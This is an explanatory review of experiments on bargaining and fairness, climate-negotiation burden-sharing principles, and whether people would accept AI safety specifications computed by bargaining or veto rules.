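In 2022, de Clippel and Rozen asked observers with no stake in the outcome to divide the earnings of three-player groups. Lu and Stancsics report that a mixture of the Shapley value and equal division described the observers' choices well. The bargainers in Zurich were closer to a mixture of the nucleolus and equal division. Observers may therefore reward people for what they contribute, while bargainers may respond to whether somebody can credibly leave.

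### Strict procedures and open chat

In theory, a well-designed procedure should lead selfish people to cooperate fully without having to trust each other. Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental Nash program*, compared two such procedures with freer bargaining in groups of four students in Osaka. If everyone is rational, the two procedures should lead all four to join one coalition, and their average payoffs should equal the Shapley value.

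In one strict procedure, players took turns stating how many points they wanted for joining a coalition. Each player made one demand, and a coalition could form once it earned enough to meet its members' demands. In the other strict procedure, a randomly chosen player proposed a division, which took effect only if all the remaining players accepted it. If anyone refused, the proposer left with what they could earn alone and the others continued. In the freer versions, players could make and change demands or offers whenever they liked for at least five minutes, and half the groups could also chat.

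The table combines the three games in which every player contributed something. The last column uses the individual agreements listed in the 2023 working paper of the same title by Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues.

| Procedure | Groups in which all four joined | Equal divisions among those groups |
|---|---|---|
| Demands in turn | 35% | 0% |
| Offers in turn | 62% | 46% |
| Free demands, no chat | 67% | 39% |
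| Free demands, chat | 75% | 78% |
| Free offers, no chat | 70% | 38% |
| Free offers, chat | 83% | 68% |

The strict procedures did worse partly because they favour whoever moves first. Players can expect the Shapley value before the order is drawn at random, but the player who moves last may get much less and find little comfort in the procedure being fair on average. The procedures also give a proposer no chance to improve an unfair proposal after another player refuses it.

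First proposals in the freer versions did no better than those in the strict procedures, but groups usually reached agreement by revising them. The advantage of the freer versions was clearest for demands. For offers, Chessa and colleagues found a significant difference in only some games. They also ran the strict and free sessions at different times between 2019 and 2022, so differences between the groups of students may explain part of the gap.

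Chat made equal division much more common. In one game, four people could earn 200 points together, but three of them could earn 160 without the fourth. An equal split gave each person 50, so those three could have gained about 3 points each by excluding the fourth. Even so, 29 of the 57 groups of four that formed with chat split equally, compared with 6 of 44 without it. Under majority rule, chat seems to have made equal division less common, perhaps because two of the three people can gain a lot by excluding the third.

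In *How robust is the equal split?*, Navarro and Veszteg (2025) found that stability mattered more than these chats suggest. Three-person agreements stayed close to equality, but mainly when an equal split wasted nothing and gave no coalition a reason to leave. A gain of 3 points may have been too small for the students in Osaka to notice or argue over.

Navarro and Veszteg also let pairs transfer payoffs, so a pair could split the largest possible total equally. In the uncapped token example, equal division without transfers gives A and B 100 each. If B took all 150 tokens, B would earn 300 and could pay A half of it, leaving both with 150. Equal splits remained common in these two-person games, but some pairs missed out on such gains. Navarro and Veszteg think this was probably because participants found the better agreement hard to work out. They suggest that people prioritize efficiency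 when an efficient agreement is easy to find, and equality when it is complicated.

### Sharing with someone who contributes nothing

The Shapley value and the nucleolus both give nothing to a player who adds nothing to any coalition. Lu and Stancsics tested this in a game where two players could earn 100 points together and the third added nothing. The third player received something in 48 of 60 outcomes, and 20 points on average. In a survey afterwards, many students rejected the principle that such a person should get nothing.

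Students in Osaka were much less generous than those in Zurich. In one of their games, three players could earn 100 points by themselves and a fourth added nothing. In the free procedures, all four joined in 14 of the 84 groups with chat and 6 of the 88 without. Including the extra player in an equal split reduced each of the others' points by a quarter in Osaka and a third in Zurich, so the size of the loss doesn't explain why the Osaka students shared less often.

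The amount of conversation might explain part of the difference. Groups in Zurich sent about 25 messages per round, while groups in Osaka that could chat sent between 2 and 5 on average. It is harder to exclude somebody after joking with them for several minutes. But the country, the game and group size also differed, so this is only a guess.

The evidence on the decision rule is better because it comes from the same game in the same laboratory. When players in Osaka made offers in turn and everyone had to accept, the player who added nothing joined the full coalition in 18 of 40 groups and received an average of 18 points in those groups. When players made demands in turn, this player joined the full coalition in none of 48 groups. Under the first rule, even this player could reject an offer and force the proposer out, so proposers had a selfish reason to offer this player points. The player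 therefore benefited more from the right to refuse than from the others' sympathy.

### People affected but not at the table

Bargaining can affect people who take no part in it, such as a city's future residents when its budget is set or a company's customers when wages are negotiated. Schwaninger studied a simple case with 144 students in Vienna. Two people had two minutes to divide 72 points between themselves and a third person, who could neither make offers nor refuse them. The bargainers exchanged only numbers and met a new partner in each round. If they didn't agree, all three got nothing.

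The split a formula gives depends on whose gains it includes. The Nash solution gives the two bargainers 36 points each and the third person nothing if it includes only the bargainers' points, but 24 points each if it treats all three as parties. The table shows what the third person received in the last 15 of the 20 rounds, after behaviour had settled.

| Points for the third person | Share of agreements |
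|---|---|
| 0 | 35% |
| 12 | 10% |
| 24 (an equal three-way split) | 24% |
| Other amounts | 31% |

The bargainers cared much more consistently about equality between themselves. They kept equal amounts in 90.5 per cent of all agreements and in 94 per cent of those that gave the third person something. People were willing to give if their partner gave just as much. They made 890 counteroffers that raised the third person's share, but offered to give up more than their partner in only 31 of them.

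As a result, a generous bargainer often couldn't help the third person. Many people gave that person nothing with one partner and a full third with another. Their preferences may not have changed between rounds, since each agreement needed a different partner's consent.

Schwaninger could explain much of this by applying the Nash solution to people who dislike inequality. Suppose the two bargainers always keep equal amounts, and each one's utility is their own points minus β/2 times the amount by which they are ahead of the third person. If they give the third person nothing, each has a utility of 36(1 − β/2). With a three-way split, each has a utility of 24, so a bargainer prefers the three-way split if β is above 2/3.

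Let A's β be 0.45, so A would rather give nothing. The outcome depends on how strongly B feels.

| B's β | Product of utilities with no transfer | Product with a three-way split | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.9 × 23.4 = 653 | 24 × 24 = 576 | no transfer |
| 0.9 | 27.9 × 19.8 = 552 | 24 × 24 = 576 | three-way split |

B prefers the three-way split in both rows, but gets it only when that preference outweighs A's. This matches how pairs tend to choose one extreme or the other. The fitted model accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in what the third person received.

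That is less impressive than it sounds, because Schwaninger chose each bargainer's β to fit the agreements. However, he also measured how much the bargainers gave away in a separate dictator game, and those amounts correlated at 0.43 with the fitted values. This partly answers the earlier objection to adjusting utilities after the fact.

The third person did better here than people outside a coalition usually do in experiments where majorities form during the bargaining. Schwaninger suggests that people may feel more responsible for someone who never had any power, or that selfish people are more likely to end up in a majority. Repeated bargaining may also weaken concern for the third person. He cites a 1998 experiment by Güth and van Damme, who added a passive third person to the ultimatum game. Equal three-way splits were common at first, but proposers later learned to use their power,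 and responders cared mainly about their own share.

### Larger groups

The Zurich, Osaka and Vienna groups had three or four members. Chessa and colleagues list games with more than four players among the cases that still need testing. Baranski and Morton could estimate the effect of group size only within the range used in earlier experiments.

The theory makes some rather implausible predictions for larger groups. In a legislature with 101 members and £10,100 to divide, the proposer in the Baron–Ferejohn model offers 50 members £100 each, keeps £5,100 and gives the other 50 nothing. The members offered £100 are supposed to accept because they can expect only £100 from another round. In a real group that size, they might well refuse and look for another proposer, but experiments with three people can't show how easily they would organise to do so.

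Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as a group grows. If each person independently accepts a proposal with a probability of 95 per cent, a group of three will agree 86 per cent of the time and a group of 100 less than 1 per cent. Free bargaining worked well in Osaka partly because four people can read one another's offers and revise their own. A group of 20 has more than a million possible coalitions, too many for anyone to consider in a five-minute chat.

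Equal division may become more attractive in a large group, because everyone can work it out without comparing coalitions. On the other hand, people may find it easier to ignore someone they never talk to. Equal division did poorly in the earlier study of fairness judgments, which included groups of up to 18, but outsiders' judgments don't show what members of such a group would accept with something to lose.

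## Which principles do climate negotiators call fair?

Nearly 200 governments take part in the United Nations climate talks and have to reach a consensus on who pays for cutting greenhouse gas emissions. In surveys of people involved in the talks, the most popular principle is that polluters should pay. But respondents disagree about whose pollution counts, and they often prefer the version that costs their own country less.

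Climate talks are a harder test of the laboratory findings because the bargainers are professionals, the sums are enormous, and countries disagree about how much each would gain from a deal. Suppose an agreement would cost three countries $1,000 million in total and prevent damage worth $800 million to A, $700 million to B and $500 million to C, but takes effect only if all three accept. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions would all give each country a net gain of $333 million, so C would pay $167 million. If C persuaded the others that it would avoid only $200 million of damage, they would pay C $33 million under the same solutions. Every country therefore has a reason to understate what it would gain.

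### Four principles and three countries

The main principles in the climate debate avoid this problem by using population, emissions and income, which are easier to measure. Lange, Löschel and colleagues (2009), in *On the Self-interested Use of Equity in International Climate Negotiations*, define four of them:

- Equal emissions per person: a country with 10 per cent of the world's people gets 10 per cent of the emission permits.
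- Equal percentage cuts: a country that produces 10 per cent of emissions gets 10 per cent of the permits.
- Polluter pays: a country that produces 10 per cent of emissions pays 10 per cent of the total cost.
- Ability to pay: a country with 10 per cent of the world's income pays 10 per cent of the total cost.

Suppose country A is rich, country B is industrialising and country C is poor. Together they emit 100 million tonnes a year and must cut this to 80 million. Cutting a tonne costs $50 in any of the three, and they can trade permits at that price.

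| Share of the total | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| Current emissions | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Past emissions | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Income | 60% | 30% | 10% |

Under equal emissions per person, A gets permits for 8 million tonnes but emits 40 million. It has to cut the other 32 million tonnes or buy permits for them, which costs $1,600 million. C gets 30 million more permits than it needs and sells them for $1,500 million.

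| Cost in millions of dollars | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 1,600 | 900 | −1,500 |
| Equal percentage cuts | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Polluter pays, current emissions | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| Polluter pays, past emissions | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Ability to pay | 600 | 300 | 100 |

A does best if the countries count current emissions, B if they count past emissions, and C if they share permits by population. Equal percentage cuts and the current version of polluter pays give the same result only because cutting a tonne costs the same everywhere. If most of the cheap cuts were in B, it would prefer equal percentage cuts, because it could cut more than 20 per cent and sell its spare permits at a profit.

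### Whose principle is cheapest?

In 2004, researchers emailed about 1,500 people involved in climate policy, and 230 took part in the survey. Of those who gave their nationality, 46 per cent came from the G77 and China, a negotiating bloc of developing countries, and 36 per cent from the European Union. Only 18 per cent of those who described their role had negotiated at a UN climate conference, so the survey mostly reflects the views of other people involved in climate policy.

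*On the Importance of Equity in International Climate Policy* (Lange, Vogt and Ziegler, 2006) analysed the respondents' own views. The most widely accepted principles included polluter pays and a rule that spares poor countries. Respondents from richer countries were less supportive of polluter pays and ability to pay, as self-interest would predict. But they were more supportive of equal emissions per person in the long run, even though that rule would normally cost rich countries the most.

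The survey also asked which principles respondents expected each of four parties to support. Lange, Löschel and colleagues compared the answers with their projections of what each principle would cost in 2020 if the world cut emissions by 15 per cent. In the table, the first number is the cost as a percentage of GDP, and the second is the share of respondents who expected strong support.

| Principle | EU | G77 and China | Russia | United States |
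|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 0.33; 40% | −0.42; 60% | 0.75; 31% | 0.69; 36% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 0.06; 51% | 0.04; 29% | 0.05; 54% | 0.07; 61% |
| Polluter pays, current emissions | 0.04; 78% | 0.06; 61% | 0.08; 43% | 0.06; 41% |
| Ability to pay | 0.06; 56% | 0.06; 66% | 0.06; 53% | 0.06; 30% |

For the EU and Russia, the cheaper a principle was, the more support respondents expected. The United States fits this pattern much less well. Leaving aside equal emissions per person, respondents expected it to support the most expensive principle most and the cheapest least. Lange and colleagues still find a statistically significant link between cost and expected support for the United States, but the link probably depends on including equal emissions per person, which would cost about ten times as much as any other principle. The expected American support for equal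 percentage cuts matches an official reason for not ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, which was that major developing countries should also take on meaningful commitments.

For the G77 and China, the researchers found no significant link between a principle's cost to the bloc and the support respondents expected from it. Respondents expected the bloc to support ability to pay slightly more than equal emissions per person, even though equal emissions per person would have earned it money. This may be because the bloc's members have very different prospects. Ability to pay looks expensive for the bloc as a whole because China and India are expected to grow, but many of its poorer members could still favour it.

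Respondents may also have been thinking of past emissions. If we count emissions since 1860, the polluter-pays rule costs the G77 and China only 0.03 per cent of GDP, which would explain why 61 per cent of respondents expected the bloc to support it. But the rule would then cost the EU 0.075 per cent, more than ability to pay or equal percentage cuts would, and the EU's strong support would no longer look self-interested. Self-interest can explain both results only if respondents assumed that each bloc would choose the version of the rule that suited it.

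These figures measure what respondents thought the parties wanted, which may not be what they actually wanted. Respondents who personally favoured a principle were more likely to expect the EU, Russia, and the G77 and China to support it.

### Do negotiators believe their own arguments?

A government that supports the principle that costs it least may be using fairness as a tactic, or its negotiators may sincerely believe the principle is fairest. The survey can't separate these explanations, but it shows that people judged their own side more kindly. Among respondents from the EU, 97 per cent thought material self-interest was important in the G77 and China's choice of principle, and 52 per cent thought the same of the EU's. Among respondents from the G77 and China, the figures were 75 and 71 per cent. The effect of judging one's own region was significant in the main analysis but disappeared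 in a more complicated and less reliable one.

Respondents as a whole were also more charitable to the EU than to the United States, even though the EU's expected positions followed its costs exactly. The public's concern for fairness was important in the EU's choice according to 88 per cent of respondents, but 44 per cent thought so of the United States.

In the 1990s, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues showed experimentally how people can come to hold such views sincerely. They had pairs of people play the plaintiff and the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident and try to settle it before a judge decided. Both players read the same evidence, but plaintiffs gave higher estimates of a fair settlement and of the judge's award than defendants did. Pairs whose estimates were further apart were less likely to settle. When players learned their roles only after reading the evidence, their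 estimates were closer together and more pairs settled. Knowing their role seems to affect how people read the evidence, so the disagreement can't be purely tactical.

This can prevent a settlement that would help both sides. Suppose the plaintiff expects the judge to award $60,000, the defendant expects $40,000, and court would cost each of them $5,000. The plaintiff won't accept less than $55,000, and the defendant won't pay more than $45,000. They can settle only if their estimates differ by no more than their combined court costs of $10,000. The gap is harder to close if they are also unwilling to accept less than they consider fair.

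Similar biases appear outside the laboratory. Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996) found that people negotiating teachers' contracts compared themselves with others in self-serving ways. But Lange and colleagues note that Dahl and Ransom's 1999 study of beliefs about tithing, or giving a tenth of one's income to a church, found relatively little self-serving bias. So did Gächter and Riedl's experiment with claims that nobody could meet in full. The bias may be stronger in a lawsuit because the evidence is complicated and each side can emphasise different parts of it. Climate negotiators have even more to choose from, including the year from which to count emissions.

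### Asking delegates to combine the principles

A survey that asks about one principle at a time can make people look more stubborn than they are. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, instead asked delegates to divide 100 per cent between seven principles and any suggestion of their own. They contacted 5,840 people, mostly delegates to the 2010 and 2011 UN conferences in Cancún and Durban, and analysed answers from 329 people in 112 countries. Nobody from India took part, although the researchers contacted more than 60 members of its delegation.

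The table gives the average weights for five of the principles. BASIC stands for Brazil, South Africa, India and China.

| Principle | EU | Mostly industrialised countries outside the EU | BASIC, without India | Other G77 countries, without small island states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal emissions per person | 20% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Equal percentage cuts | 7% | 11% | 8% | 10% |
| Ability to pay | 16% | 16% | 15% | 12% |
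| Polluter pays, current emissions | 20% | 15% | 14% | 20% |
| Polluter pays, emissions since 1990 | 13% | 12% | 21% | 25% |

Most of the remaining weight went to two consumer-pays principles, which count the emissions from the goods a country consumes instead of those it produces.

Self-interest is easiest to see in the two versions of the polluter-pays principle. Developing countries gave about twice as much weight to emissions since 1990 as industrialised countries did. The BASIC countries, whose emissions were growing quickly, gave less weight to current emissions than the rest of the G77. Opinions differed least on ability to pay, which richer countries gave slightly more weight than poorer ones, although it would make them pay more.

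Fewer than 3 per cent of delegates put all their weight on one principle, and more than 80 per cent gave some weight to at least half of the options. Kesternich and colleagues see this as a general willingness to make concessions. But asking people to divide 100 per cent among eight boxes encourages them to spread their answers, and delegates give up nothing by assigning 10 per cent to an opponent's principle on a survey. An even spread would put 12.5 per cent in each box, and the overall averages for the seven principles were all between 10 and 19 per cent.

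The weights also don't show how much money a delegate is conceding. We can apply them to the three-country example if we leave out the consumer-pays principles and the delegates' own suggestions, and use the past-emissions row for emissions since 1990. With the EU delegates' weights, A pays $812 million and C receives $337 million. With the weights from the other G77 countries, A pays $681 million and C receives $118 million. So in this example, the EU delegates would ask more of a rich country than the delegates from developing countries.

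Nearly all of this comes from equal emissions per person, the same principle that didn't fit self-interest in 2004. Kesternich and colleagues suggest that developing countries may gain less from it as their emissions per person rise and Europe's fall. The survey asked about the period up to 2050, so some delegates may well have considered this. Others may not have worked out what their countries would lose under the weights they chose. More than a quarter of all delegates gave equal emissions per person no weight, while only 14 per cent gave none to ability to pay.

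### Do shared principles limit what a country can demand?

Even if governments choose principles out of self-interest, having to defend their demands as fair may restrain them. Lange and colleagues argue that a party with no fairness argument for its position loses bargaining power. In the three-country example, country A can cite a principle that supports paying $400 million, but none that supports paying $100 million.

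How much this helps depends on which principles the parties recognise. If each country insists on the principle that costs it least, A offers $400 million, B offers $250 million and C demands $1,500 million, leaving them $1,850 million short of what the cuts cost. If they agree to drop equal emissions per person, C pays $50 million under its cheapest remaining principle, and the shortfall drops to $300 million. Ruling out one principle removes most of the disagreement, but C loses $1,550 million and would probably not consider the exclusion neutral.

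Some evidence suggests that people involved in the talks care about fairness for its own sake, not only as a tactic. Dannenberg, Sturm and Vogt (2007), in *Do Equity Preferences Matter in Climate Negotiations?*, had people with experience of international climate policy play two simple games online. The players were considerably averse to inequality, both when they were behind and when they were ahead. But the experiment doesn't show whether they would want to equalise emissions, costs or percentage cuts in a climate treaty, which is what the parties disagree about.

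Citizens seem to agree more than negotiators do. *Citizens' perceptions of justice in international climate policy* reports a survey of more than 3,300 people in China, Germany and the United States. In all three countries, people ranked responsibility for emissions first, followed by ability to pay, equal emissions per person and equal percentage cuts. However, this shared ranking only loosely limits what people can demand, because a Chinese and an American respondent can both put responsibility first but disagree about whether to count emissions from 1860 or from today.

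Governments have so far avoided choosing one formula. Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country decides its own contribution. According to Kesternich and colleagues, Winkler and colleagues examined 163 of the pledges and found that countries differed widely in how well they supported their claims to be contributing fairly. Tørstad and Sælen (2017) found that the old division between industrialised and developing countries was still the most consistent predictor of the views on fairness in governments' official position papers. *Inequity, Inequality, Inaction* (2025), a Civil Society Equity Review report by campaign groups, still assessed new national pledges by whether countries were doing their fair share.

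## Would people accept an AI safety specification computed by a bargaining rule?

If a computer worked out the limits on an AI system from people's answers to a questionnaire, the people affected couldn't defend a principle, make concessions or refuse to sign, as climate delegates can. The closest evidence comes from studies in which an algorithm divided rent, chores and snacks, and most participants didn't find the results unfair. But a safety specification involves risks as well as goods, and people may disagree about what would happen without one.

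### The proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should prove limits on what an AI system will do instead of relying only on tests. Besides the safety specification, this approach needs a world model, which describes how the system affects the world, and a verifier, which checks the system against the specification and produces a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

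For example, the specification for an AI system that balances a power grid might limit the chance of a major blackout to 1 per cent a year. The verifier can show that the system meets this limit, but not that 1 per cent is the right limit. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally settle such questions by collective deliberation.

Bargaining solutions could be used when deliberation doesn't produce agreement. The idea appears in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which offered £3.4 million for research on the social side of its AI safety programme. One question was which bargaining solutions could best handle irreconcilable differences in people's goals and tolerance for risk. A bargaining rule might combine several specifications into one score for everything the system could do, or it might select the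 system's behaviour directly.

The programme has changed since then. ARIA had hoped to show that powerful AI should operate only behind "gatekeepers", AI systems that check other AI systems. In May 2026, programme director Nora Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on this had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The interest in bargaining solutions remains, including for cases where people's attitudes to risk are only partly known. Ammann wants specifications to be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which experiments can test at least in part.

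### How a specification differs from a laboratory bargain

| | Typical bargaining experiment | Specification for a power-grid AI |
|---|---|---|
| What people can compare | money, tickets or chips | private scores |
| What happens without agreement | the experimenter states a payoff | people may disagree about it |
| What they bargain over | a sum of money | risks and benefits that fall on different people |
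| Who settles it | the people who receive the money | a formula that uses people's answers |

The first difference matters because bargainers tend to equalise whatever they can all see, as the lottery experiments showed. Nobody can see whether one person's 7 out of 10 means the same as another's. People might therefore ignore the scores and try to agree on a limit halfway between the ones they prefer.

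When people divide £10, halfway between two offers is a single number, so it can easily become a focal point. With risks, however, it isn't clear where halfway is. Suppose one group would tolerate a blackout every 10 years on average, and another group only one every 1,000 years. Averaging the two yearly rates allows a blackout about every 20 years, while averaging the two intervals allows one every 505 years. If both groups change their demand by the same factor, they meet at one every 100 years.

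### Doubling one group's scores

A bargaining rule avoids this problem by using the scores people give the limits instead of the limits themselves. But the result may depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose households mainly want cheap electricity, hospitals mainly want a reliable supply, and both score four possible limits on blackouts. The scores measure how much each group gains compared with having no AI on the grid.

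| Limit | Households | Hospitals | Product | Hospitals, doubled | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very loose | 10 | 2 | 20 | 4 | 40 |
| Loose | 8 | 4 | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Moderate | 6 | 6 | 36 | 12 | 72 |
| Strict | 4 | 8 | 32 | 16 | 64 |

The Nash solution selects the moderate limit with either set of scores, because doubling one group's scores doubles every product. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also selects the moderate limit both times, because that limit comes closest to giving both groups the same fraction of their best score. Equal gains selects the moderate limit, where both groups gain 6, but after the doubling it selects the loose limit, where both gain 8.

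Whether the groups would call that move fair probably depends on why the scores doubled. If the researchers only replaced a 10-point questionnaire with a 20-point one, hospitals would have good reason to object to a looser limit, because nothing about their situation has changed. The Nash solution looks better in that case.

If hospitals gain twice as much, households might complain that the moderate limit gives them 6 and hospitals 12. Bargainers in Paris and Tokyo acted on a similar complaint when they gave fewer hens to the farmer whose hens laid more eggs. But hospitals could reply that they gain more because patients may die in a blackout, which is a reason for a stricter limit. Many people would agree, but neither rule moves toward a stricter limit. As in the fruit problems, what people consider fair may depend on what the numbers represent.

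The scale also affects which scores people have a reason to report. Under equal gains, hospitals do better by understating their benefit, much as countries do in climate talks. If they halve their original scores, the rule selects the strict limit, where both groups appear to gain 4. If the designer instead picks the limit with the highest total score, hospitals do better by exaggerating. All four limits total 12 with the original scores, but the strict limit has the highest total once hospitals double theirs.

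The Nash solution removes the incentive to inflate or shrink a whole set of scores, but not the incentive to lie about particular options. If hospitals score the loose limit 2 instead of 4 and the moderate limit 4 instead of 6, the Nash solution selects the strict limit.

### Who sets the fallback?

The scores above are based on a fallback of no AI on the grid if the parties don't agree. The operator might say that it would install the system anyway, with whatever limit it liked. Suppose that outcome is worth 6 to households and 1 to hospitals on the original scale. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions then all select the loose limit instead of the moderate one. Hospitals lose 2 points because the fallback is different, although nobody's opinion of the four limits has changed.

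A formula may also give a strong fallback more influence than people would give it themselves. In Aberdeen, when both fallbacks were worth less than half the money, people responded to them less than the Nash solution predicts. If residents negotiated over the grid directly, they might respond just as weakly to the operator's threat, whereas a computer applying the Nash solution would give the threat the full effect that the solution predicts.

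In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026), each stakeholder judges possible AI deployments on its own scale and accepts those that reach a minimum it sets. A deployment can be a random mixture, such as sending 90 per cent of requests to a capable but riskier model and 10 per cent to a more robust one.

Suppose a business scores the risky model 9 and the robust one 3, and requires an average of at least 6. It will accept any mixture that sends at least half the requests to the risky model. A regulator scores the risky model 2 and the robust one 8, and requires an average of at least 4, so it will accept sending up to two thirds of requests to the risky model. Any share between a half and two thirds satisfies both.

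This avoids having to agree on a common fallback, but each party can demand more by raising its threshold. If the regulator requires 6 instead of 4, no mixture is acceptable to both. Averages can also hide the risk to individuals, and a patient whose request goes to the risky model may not be much comforted that the average request was safe enough.

### How people judge divisions made by an algorithm

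*Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions* (Lee and Baykal, 2017) studied 55 people who used Spliddit, a free website that divides things by formulas with proven fairness properties. In groups of two to five, they divided rent or chores in an imaginary shared flat, real snacks, or the credit for winning a guessing game, with $10 shared according to that credit. Each person entered their preferences privately, saw the website's result, and rated how fair it was.

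Of the 55 people, 30 per cent rated their own result as less than fair, and 36 per cent rated the whole group's result that way. With so few people, the true figure for their own results could be anywhere from about 20 to 40 per cent. The formulas' proofs evidently didn't persuade everybody, but most people didn't object.

Interviews suggested two main reasons for the objections. The formulas assumed one idea of fairness and left out altruism and relationships within the group, and people made mistakes when they turned their preferences into numbers. With chores, for example, they had to say how many times they would do one task to avoid doing another once. Most people never think about washing dishes this way, and it would be even harder to say how many minor blackouts are as bad as one major blackout.

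When Spliddit divides goods, each user must spread exactly 1,000 points over the items, so no one can double all their scores. This makes the scores look comparable, but only by assuming that everyone has the same amount at stake. If a safety questionnaire did the same, a patient on a ventilator and someone facing a minor inconvenience, such as resetting an oven clock, would both get 1,000 points.

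In a second experiment, Lee and Baykal asked groups to divide chores that they then had to do in a kitchen laboratory. Some groups used Spliddit and others talked it over. People judged the decisions made by discussion to be fairer, though their judgments depended on their power within the group and their knowledge of programming. Lee and Baykal suggest that discussion made people feel responsible for the result and let each group decide what fairness meant.

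That result is discouraging for a computed specification, but it doesn't show whether people disliked the algorithm or the divisions it produced. Groups that talk may well agree on different divisions, so a participant who preferred discussion may only have preferred its outcome.

A study of rent division comes closer to measuring opinions of the outcome alone. It starts from the fact that many ways of dividing a rent can be envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's room at that room's price. Suppose two people share a flat that costs £1,000. A values the large room at £700 and the small one at £300, while B values them at £560 and £440. A should take the large room, and any price for it between £560 and £700 is envy-free. At £560, A gains £140 and B gains nothing, while at £630 each gains £70.

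*Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2017) compared arbitrary envy-free rents with the maximin solution, which makes the smallest gain as large as possible without causing envy. With two people, this gives both the same gain, as in the £630 example. The researchers emailed 344 people who had used Spliddit to divide their rent, and 46 took part. The participants saw both solutions for their own flat and judged the maximin solution significantly fairer.

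The participants were judging a real problem from their own lives, which is rare in this literature. Both solutions came from a computer, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain the difference. However, these people had already chosen to let a website divide their rent, and only 13 per cent of those invited took part. Dividing rent is also much more like a laboratory bargaining task than like choosing a safety specification, because the gains are in money and the total is fixed. In the two-person example, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions would also set the price at £630, so a preference for that price isn't evidence that people prefer one of the three rules to the others.

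### Negotiating with an egalitarian machine

People may accept a rule more readily if they can argue with it. In *A Fairness-Driven Method for Learning Human-Compatible Negotiation Strategies*, Shea and Yu (2024) built an AI agent that aims for equal gains when it sells a used car. The seller could go no lower than $12,500 and the buyer no higher than $13,500, so a price of $13,000 gave both the same gain. Thirty people bargained by chat with this agent and with OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

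| | Egalitarian agent | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $13,032 | $12,702 |
| Average difference between the two gains, as a share of the $1,000 surplus | 30% | 61% |
| "How good of a negotiator is the bot?" (1 to 5) | 4.10 | 3.97 |
| "How human-like is the bot's negotiation?" (1 to 5) | 3.93 | 3.97 |

The agent produced more equal deals, but that doesn't show people thought the deals were fair. Shea and Yu calculated fairness from the payoffs and didn't ask the buyers about it. The small difference in the ratings is also weak evidence, since someone may call an opponent a good negotiator because it bargained hard. Buyers paid the egalitarian agent $330 more on average than they paid GPT-4.

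Whether buyers walked away would be the most relevant evidence of acceptance. Shea and Yu left out conversations in which a buyer ended the talks instead of accepting a profitable price, because they considered this irrational or a misunderstanding. They report removing only conversations with GPT-4. This is mildly encouraging for the egalitarian agent, but that agent was programmed to concede almost everything on its last turn, so a patient buyer had little reason to leave.

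### Vetoes instead of a bargain

Researchers who study how to combine preferences about AI don't agree that bargaining is the right model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several alternatives, including consensus, random choice and making the worst-off person as well off as possible, and says each involves a different moral priority. ARIA's own programme funds a project on combining people's safety preferences, led by the computer scientist Markus Brill, and one of the project's results is a method based on consent instead of bargaining.

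In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask each person to rank the options and say which ones are acceptable, then remove the options that society shouldn't consent to. Their preferred rule, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, never keeps an option that fewer than half the people accept. It also lets a smaller group block an option if every member rejects it and ranks it low enough.

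For example, suppose 100 people judge ten possible limits on blackouts. Seventy-five accept all ten, while the other 25 reject all ten and agree on which are worst. A majority rule would keep every limit. A strictly proportional veto would let the 25 objectors block the two limits they consider worst. The approval-weighted rule would let the objectors block three, because it compares them with the 75 supporters instead of with all 100 people.

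This rule uses only rankings and a line between acceptable and unacceptable, so doubling somebody's scores can't affect it, but it also ignores how strongly people feel about an option, except through where they rank it. It may leave several options, so society still needs a way to choose between them. A bargaining rule could make that final choice, and a minority might accept it more readily once the limits it fears most had been ruled out.

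Dong and colleagues tried the rules on existing data, including 319 cases in which people had ranked four AI answers to an ethical question and could mark answers as unacceptable. In 50 of these cases, majority approval kept an answer that a minority could have blocked with a proportional veto. In 52 cases, the proportional veto alone kept an answer that less than half of the people approved of. The approval-weighted rule does neither, by definition. These results show how often the rules would matter in practice, but nobody asked the people in the data which rule they considered fair. Dong and colleagues also leave to later work how plausible people find explanations of why the rule blocked an option.

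### Accepting the result or accepting the procedure

Someone can dislike a specification and still accept the way society chose it. Voters who lose an election usually accept how it was decided, as did the players in Norwich who lost at rock-paper-scissors and took the smaller payoff. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes voting as an acceptable way of resolving disagreements in many human institutions, and leaves comparable processes for AI to future research. A bargaining formula has no such history, and very few people have ever used one.

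People can also accept a result but object to the procedure that produced it. A household might be happy with the moderate limit on blackouts but object to a formula that would have produced a looser one if the operator had made a stronger threat. The rent study measured opinions of the result, while Lee and Baykal's kitchen experiment did not separate the result from the procedure. Neither shows whether people would keep to a procedure after it gave them an unfavorable result.

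People's answers may also depend on what they think the alternative is. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that AI systems today often ignore the preferences of the people they affect, and compares this to an extreme form of dictatorship. Someone who would rather vote than use a formula might still prefer the formula to letting the AI company decide alone.

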